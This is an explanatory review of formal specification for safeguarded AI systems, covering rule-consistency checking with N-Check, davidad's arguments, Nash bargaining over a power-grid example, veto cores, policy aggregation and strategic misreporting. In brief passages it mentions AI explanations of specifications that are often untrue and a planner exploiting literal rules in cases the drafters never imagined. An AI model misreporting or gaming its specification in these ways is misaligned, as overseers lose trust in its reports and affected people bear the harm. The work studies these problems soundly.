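*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of the approach. Eight experts, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, worked in small teams on nine projects, including a robot that dresses people and a drone that treats diseased trees. They wrote 233 rules, reviewed them by hand and agreed on them. A solver-based tool, N-Check, then examined each project in under a minute. The paper reports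 62 faults, but its itemised results add up to 68: 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 gaps. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 faults for the same number of rules. By any of these counts, the teams had agreed on rules that contained dozens of faults. The experts co-authored the 2024 paper but worked separately from the colleagues who built the tool.

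Melani and colleagues give a railway example of how people overlook conflicts between requirements. The first requirement is that at every time step from 3 to 50, an angle must reach 80 degrees at some point between 5 and 20 steps later. The second is that whenever the angle is at least 80 between steps 10 and 60, it must stay below 60 from 20 to 40 steps afterwards. Each sounds reasonable, but no signal can satisfy both. Applied at step 5, the first requirement makes the angle reach 80 somewhere between steps 10 and 25. The second then keeps it below 60 for 21 consecutive steps, during which the first still requires it to reach 80 at least once in every 16 steps.

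Solvers are good at finding contradictions like this one, but N-Check can find a gap only by comparing the rules with a list of concerns that people have written down. If nobody lists "patient on a ventilator during a cut", the software will not report that the rules ignore it. N-Check also misses some conflicts in which no single response is blocked outright. No consistency check can show that a limit of ten minutes should have been five, or that a microphone is a poor way to detect assent. Language that resembles English does not help with such faults. "When a cut begins, then power returns within 10 minutes" is a natural SLEEC rule, but a brief flicker of power satisfies it because the language treats events as instantaneous.

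Some of the reported gaps led to arguments about values. One team had to decide whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. When two groups want incompatible things, a solver can locate the conflict, but settling it takes a vote or a bargain.

Kolyakov and colleagues also tested a new display for the tool. The old version illustrated a conflict with a sequence of events and the value of every measurement at each moment. The new one shows only the values that matter to the conflict. All four people who tried both versions resolved faults faster with the new one. The sample is very small, but the result fits the TiCoder study. Rewording a formula made no difference in the capture-the-flag experiment, whereas TiCoder and this tool both show people a specific case.

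### davidad's defence of formal specifications

davidad anticipated much of this in 2022. He considered the objection that people have no formal specification in their heads and are bad at evaluating formal statements of even a few hundred lines, so an AI system might as well refer directly to their informal judgement. He replied that informal judgement is itself buggy and inconsistent, both between people and within one person. The SLEEC projects support him here. A human carer with vague instructions to respect refusals and to respond to fires would face the same conflict as the robot, and nobody would discover it before the fire.

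He also hopes that formal descriptions could be surprisingly compact, if the world divides naturally into concepts that people and machines share. But compactness alone is not enough, since people misjudged more than half of the capture-the-flag formulas, which had at most 49 symbols and concerned nothing more complicated than positions on a grid. Shared concepts would help with words such as "hospital" and "power", where the repaired formula is weakest, but would not stop anyone from putting two operators in the wrong order.

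davidad cites code review as a precedent for checking large formal texts. Google's software has several billion lines and is highly reliable, and he says at least three people have reviewed each line. But Google's reviewers can run the code, and users complain when it fails. A specification for a power grid gets that kind of feedback only once the policy is operating, when a mistake may already have hurt someone. The experts who approved the empty list and the teams who agreed on faulty SLEEC rules had only the text to judge from. The comparison with code review is fair if reviewers of specifications also get solvers and test cases.

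davidad would let AI assistants explain specifications to people, with the warning that reading a model's explanation is no substitute for understanding the formal text, because such explanations are often untrue. TiCoder largely avoids this problem. The model proposes candidates, but running them determines what each one does, so the user does not have to take the model's word for it. For a grid policy, the world model would have to take the place of running the program. Ammann's programme wants similar tools for auditors, which would bring edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions to their attention. Of davidad's arguments, this one has the most experimental support. Its weak point is the choice of examples, since an assistant that misunderstands the hospital may never think of the case that would expose the misunderstanding.

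The last argument is davidad's historical claim that laws, which draw increasingly formal lines around definitely bad things, deserve credit for much of the reduction in bad things over human history. Yet a judge can decline to apply a statute literally to a case its drafters never imagined, and a planner that searches for high-scoring policies may well find such cases and use them. Law also leaves a great deal open. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits set by law and safety rules, and soft ethics, the choices within those limits on which reasonable people differ. The legal precedent therefore supports davidad's short list of safety features much better than it supports formal specifications of everything stakeholders will bargain over.

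### Keeping a specification up to date

A proof holds for one policy, one formula and one set of models, and changing any of them can invalidate it. Software can do much of the work of handling these changes. Ammann wants a database that can reject changes submitted without a proof, and that shows which constraint is violated when two people's edits conflict. She also wants monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model during operation, since a model that no longer fits the grid undermines every proof that relies on it.

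Changing preferences are harder to handle. Autili and colleagues argue that ethical preferences vary too much between people and over time for designers to fix them in advance. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment, where the acceptable disturbance to wildlife may depend on the season and on local feeling. They propose that designers specify how the system collects and revises preferences, and that the system negotiates those preferences within hard limits while it runs. A proof completed before deployment covers only the formula that existed at the time, so it would not cover later revisions. One compromise would be to fix the hard limits and prove that the policy respects them whatever preferences it later receives. That is a much stronger theorem, and fewer policies will satisfy it. Calinescu and colleagues also consider how to adapt rules during operation without losing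 the formal guarantees to be an open problem.

Validation by example reduces some of the work of maintaining a specification. In the TiCoder study, the tests that developers had approved could be reused to check later versions of the code. An operator could likewise keep the trajectories that the hospital accepted or rejected and run them again after every change to the formula or the world model. People would then have to review only the cases where the verdict had changed or the description no longer made sense. But these checks reveal only changes in the specification, so they would miss a change in what the hospital wants. If the hospital buys ventilators with batteries that last an hour, every stored case still passes, and the grid keeps to the ten-minute limit, to the households' detriment, until somebody asks the hospital again.

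## Combining many people's preferences into one specification

A power grid can follow only one policy at a time, however many specifications its stakeholders write. *Standpoint Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) extends temporal logic so that a single formal framework can represent several parties' conflicting specifications. This helps record the disagreement but does not settle it. Stakeholders still have to decide which policies to allow and which of those to choose. Voting and bargaining are ways to choose a policy, and davidad's bargaining solver is meant for this step. Deciding which policies to allow is a matter of collective consent, which researchers have only recently begun to study formally.

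### Why rankings are not enough

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns stakeholders' preferences into one outcome, and points out that current systems often ignore such preferences altogether. The simplest input to such a rule is a ranking from each person. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting four modest conditions:

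- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how individuals order those two.

Most voting rules avoid the theorem's result by dropping its last condition, but they can then produce different winners from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules produce three different winners. The majority preferences form a cycle because 12 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A.

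Rankings also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose the hospital and the households rank three policies in opposite orders, with a compromise in the middle of both lists. Each side would give the same ranking whether it considered the compromise nearly as good as its favourite or barely better than its worst option, but in the second case both sides would rather toss a coin between their favourites than accept the compromise.

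Bargaining theory therefore requires more information. Each stakeholder needs a utility for every policy, on a scale where the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. The theory also requires a disagreement point, which is what each stakeholder gets if bargaining fails and the baseline for measuring their gains.

### Bargaining over the power cuts

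The 2023 roadmap from the AI Objectives Institute, an organisation that works on public input to AI, proposes John Nash's solution. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), it selects the one that maximises the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

An advantage of the product is that the parties don't need a common scale for utility. If the households alone restate their utilities in units a tenth the size, every policy's product grows tenfold, so the choice stays the same. A sum of utilities could favour a different policy after the same change.

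For the disagreement point, davidad's code for the roadmap uses a "random dictator": chance picks one stakeholder, who then chooses alone. Treat the households as one party, and suppose there are three policies:

| Policy | Hospital | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital first: never cut the hospital | 1 | 0 |
| Strict rotation: rotate cuts without exception | 0 | 1 |
| Restoration: rotate cuts, but restore the hospital within ten minutes | 0.8 | 0.6 |

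A random dictator picks hospital first or strict rotation with equal probability, so the disagreement point is (0.5, 0.5). Restoration gives gains of 0.3 and 0.1, with a product of 0.03. A lottery does slightly better. If the solver picks restoration with probability p and strict rotation otherwise, the product is

(0.8p − 0.5)(0.5 − 0.4p)

which reaches its maximum of 0.03125 at p = 15/16. The hospital's expected utility is then 0.75 and the households' is 0.625. Mixing in some chance of hospital first would only lower the product.

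So one time in sixteen, the solver selects a policy that breaks the hospital's ten-minute limit. Under Nash's rule, the limit can be traded like any other preference, and it does not help if the hospital cares about it more strongly. Suppose the hospital values restoration at 0.99, almost as good as never losing power. Strict rotation is now far worse for the hospital than both alternatives, yet its probability rises from 6 to about 12 per cent. This happens because the hospital already gains so much from restoration that the product grows faster when the households gain a little more.

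The result also depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed if talks fail. Here it is a winter under one randomly chosen stakeholder, which is unrealistic because failed talks about a real grid would likely lead to unplanned blackouts. If blackouts are the disagreement point instead, and are worth 0 to both sides, the solver picks restoration with certainty.

The roadmap allows lotteries over decisions because a mix of two feasible decisions is not always feasible itself. It suggests first listing the Pareto-optimal decisions and then optimising the probability of each. In 2023 the code handled only two players, and the roadmap left larger groups for later work.

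### How a ban changes the bargain

Banning strict rotation before bargaining starts, the obvious remedy, lowers the households' utility from 0.625 to 0.3. Their favourite among the remaining policies is restoration, so a random dictator now picks hospital first or restoration with equal probability, which is worth (0.9, 0.3). No lottery between the two policies can improve on this for one side without hurting the other, so the disagreement point is also the solution.

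Most of that loss comes from recomputing the disagreement point. If that point had stayed at (0.5, 0.5), the solver would have chosen restoration with certainty, leaving the households with 0.6. A ban intended only to protect patients also weakens the households' fallback position, because they can no longer threaten to impose strict rotation.

The households could ask for a ban of their own. They might argue that every home needs a minimum supply, which rules out hospital first. With the disagreement point recomputed each time, the outcomes are:

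| Banned policies | Hospital | Households |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Strict rotation | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hospital first | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each side does better with its own ban in place, whatever the other side does. Whoever sets the limits therefore shapes the bargain.

### Deciding which policies to allow

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an ARIA-funded project, studies how a group should set limits on which options are permitted. Each person gives a utility for every option and says which options she finds acceptable. A rule then permits all, some or none of the options. Because somebody else will later choose from the permitted set, every option in it has to be defensible on its own.

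Dong and colleagues give three reasons to block an option: too few people approve of it, it imposes a disproportionate cost on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. An approval threshold, such as a majority, addresses the first reason, but it cannot distinguish scattered, mild disapproval from the united opposition of a group that would bear all the harm.

For minorities they adapt Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core, in which a group with x per cent of the voters can veto x per cent of the options. Let n be the number of people, s the size of a group, and b the share of all options that every member of the group ranks above the option in dispute. Under the disapproval veto core, the group blocks the option if every member disapproves of it and

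b > 1 − s/n

This protects minorities but may admit an option that almost nobody likes, if its opponents disagree about what would be better. The approval-weighted veto core corrects this by comparing the group with the number of people who approve of the option, a:

s/a > 1 − b

Suppose seven people out of ten approve a rota. The other three disapprove, and each ranks the same six of the ten options above it, and no others. A majority threshold admits the rota. The disapproval veto core also admits it, because 0.6 is less than 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The approval-weighted core blocks it, because 3/7 is about 0.43, which exceeds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

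The approval-weighted core never admits an option that fewer than half the people approve, yet it gives small groups only slightly more power than the disapproval core does. In a population of 100, a united group of 10 can be sure of blocking 10 per cent of the options under the disapproval core and 11 per cent under the approval-weighted core. A united group of 40 can be sure of blocking 40 per cent under the first and 67 per cent under the second.

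Dong and colleagues remove options that are clearly worse than others by comparing the options in pairs by majority. A person who approves of one option and disapproves of the other counts as preferring the first. They keep the options that match or beat every other option, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If any options have everyone's approval, only those remain. Applying this filter after the approval-weighted core addresses all three reasons.

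Both veto cores are vulnerable to whoever writes the list of options, because they count options. If someone adds five variants of a rota that the three objectors like even less, the share they rank above the disputed rota falls from 6/10 to 6/15. The approval-weighted core then admits the disputed rota, since 3/7 is less than 1 − 6/15 = 0.6, although nobody has changed their mind. Conitzer and colleagues discuss the same problem in voting, where near-identical alternatives, or "clones", can change the winner. Software can generate thousands of near-identical rotas, so a grid would need some rule for grouping them.

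### Tests on real and simulated votes

Dong and colleagues applied the rules to five datasets: CoVal's rankings of chatbot answers, surveys about political elections, judgments on who should receive a kidney, dilemmas for self-driving cars, and simulated votes. In 50 of 319 CoVal cases, the majority threshold admitted an answer that the disapproval veto core would have blocked to protect a minority. The same happened in 37 of 60 kidney cases, but in none of the election or driving cases.

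The disapproval veto core, by contrast, was too permissive. It allowed options without majority approval in 52 CoVal cases and in every election, kidney and driving case. In the typical election, only 4 per cent of voters approved of the least popular candidate it allowed.

The approval-weighted core has neither fault by definition, so the useful experimental finding is that simpler rules often fail on real preferences. CoVal is weak evidence about consent in particular, because flagging an answer as unacceptable was optional and an answer may be unflagged only because nobody bothered to flag it.

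The filter for better options can rule out almost every option. In the kidney cases, it often left only one permitted recipient out of 100. If a grid policy were chosen this way, the hospital and the households would have almost nothing to bargain over.

### Describing the permitted set to a machine

Software can test each policy on a short list against the veto cores. But a grid operator can divide a shortage in infinitely many ways, so software needs a description of the whole permitted set. Dong and colleagues report that this set can be non-convex, meaning a mixture of two permitted policies may be forbidden, and that nobody knows whether a concise description exists. This is a serious gap in davidad's plan, because without a description a prover has nothing to check a policy against, and a bargaining solver that relies on lotteries may combine permitted policies into a forbidden one.

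*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) offers a partial solution. It represents each policy by how often each combination of state and action occurs under that policy. The possible policies then form a polytope, a many-sided solid. The paper scores a policy for each person by the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies that person likes less. This allows voting over infinitely many policies without comparing one person's utilities with another's.

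One algorithm finds a policy in Moulin's veto core by going through the n stakeholders in turn and removing the policies each likes least, about 1/n of the original volume at a time. The remaining policies are those that give each stakeholder at least a certain expected score. This list of n minimum scores is short and easy to check. The policies that meet it form a convex set, and all of them lie in the core, up to a small error. As a specification, the list would be stricter than necessary, and the minimums depend on the order in which stakeholders take their turns.

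Alamdari and colleagues also look for the policy that does best for the least satisfied stakeholder. They measure satisfaction by volume, meaning the share of all policies that the stakeholder likes less than the chosen one. They prove that there is always a policy that each stakeholder prefers to at least 37 per cent of all policies, and that no higher guarantee holds in general. In a simulation, an inspector could visit only one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five stakeholders cared about a different warehouse. The stakeholders' rewards were deliberately given different scales, which distorts a sum. Maximising the sum of the rewards almost ignored one stakeholder and gave a Gini coefficient of 0.44, compared with 0.02 for the volume-based rule.

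The volume measure can mislead, however, because it compares a policy with all possible policies. Most possible grid policies switch lines on and off more or less at random, so a household may prefer a policy to 90 per cent of them and still find it intolerable. Alamdari and colleagues also assume that each person's utility is a sum of rewards over time and that everyone knows how the system responds to actions. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which computes welfare-maximising policies for several parties by convex optimisation, also assumes this knowledge. davidad's world model instead contains a range of probabilities, so each minimum score would have to hold in the worst case. Alamdari and colleagues say their methods need better algorithms to handle more than thousands of stakeholders, states and actions, and a town's grid could easily exceed that.

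ARIA's 2024 call pointed to another approach, which starts from the formal specifications. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) train a system on simple reach-avoid tasks, then combine the tasks with "and", "or" and "not" without further training. To combine two tasks, the system gives each action the lower of its two task scores for "and" and the higher for "or". One version minimises the number of undesirable regions the system passes through, while another avoids certain regions even if that makes the route much longer.

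Joining requirements with "and" or "or" works well when one user wants several things, but it does not resolve a conflict between users. Joining the hospital's specification to the households' with "and" may produce one that no policy can satisfy, while "or" lets the system satisfy whichever is easier. Taking the lower of two people's scores would also require the scores to be on a common scale.

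### Strategic answers

Everything so far assumes that people tell the truth, but they may do better by lying. In the bargain without bans, the hospital could claim that restoration is worth only 0.6 to it instead of 0.8. The solver would then choose restoration with certainty, giving the hospital a true value of 0.8 instead of the 0.75 it would get by telling the truth. The households' value would drop from 0.625 to 0.6.

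Averaging people's preferences can put minorities at a disadvantage. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal to do this for self-driving cars, representing each person's preferences as an arrow whose direction shows which features matter to them. In their model, when two groups answer honestly, the minority wins less than its share of disputes. A 30 per cent minority wins about 26 per cent if the groups' arrows are at right angles, and about 4 per cent if they are 170 degrees apart. When the groups answer strategically, the majority can exaggerate enough to cancel out the minority's report. If the groups settle into a stable pair of fixed strategies, the majority wins every dispute.

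The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every reasonable voting rule for choosing among three or more options sometimes rewards a dishonest ranking. Alamdari and colleagues reply that manipulation becomes difficult if software infers preferences from behaviour, since people would have to behave as if their false preferences were real. davidad prefers to learn people's preferences through conversation, where lying is easy, so this reply doesn't apply to his approach.

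If stakeholders only have to choose a number, such as the lowest acceptable indoor temperature, taking the median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with ratings of 3, 6 and 6. If the first person reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median remains 6.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that if each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features, no one acting alone can gain by lying under two broader methods. One is the random dictator. The other is a separate vote on each decision the system may face, which records the side each person takes but not how strongly she feels.

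Both methods have drawbacks. In the power-cut example, a random dictator gives each side 0.5, well below the 0.75 and 0.625 that honest bargaining achieves. Feffer (2023) notes, in a summary of the work on averaging, that people may dislike having a stranger decide for them. Separate votes would let several thousand households outvote the hospital every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, which would protect the hospital, but their proofs about honesty do not extend to that method.

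The veto cores limit the damage from lying in a different way. Dong and colleagues assume honest answers and leave incentives to future work. But under the disapproval core, three people out of ten acting alone can block at most two of ten options. Lying can change which options they block, but it cannot raise that limit.

### Who is counted

None of these methods determines who counts as a stakeholder, and that decision can matter more than the choice of method. The worked bargain gave the hospital and the households as a group equal chances of being dictator. If the hospital and each of 4,000 households had an equal chance instead, the disagreement point would be almost exactly (0, 1), and the solver would choose strict rotation more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

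Conitzer and colleagues would start with everyone the system affects. Where asking everyone is impractical, they suggest a representative sample, as in a citizens' assembly, or elected representatives. Small children, animals and unconscious patients would need someone to speak for them. Conitzer and colleagues also question whether every voice should count equally, since some people know more than others.

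These suggestions make the selection more defensible, but they leave open how many votes a hospital should get. The veto cores protect minorities in proportion to their numbers, so a hospital with one vote among thousands has practically no protection. Suppose instead that it casts one vote on behalf of each of the 1,500 patients it expects over the winter. All of these patients would prefer either of the other policies to strict rotation, while all 4,000 households approve of strict rotation. The patients are then 27 per cent of the voters. Blocking strict rotation takes more than a third of the votes under the disapproval core and more than a quarter under the approval-weighted core, so only the latter would protect them. Many of the patients also live in the 4,000 households, and somebody has to decide whether to count them twice.
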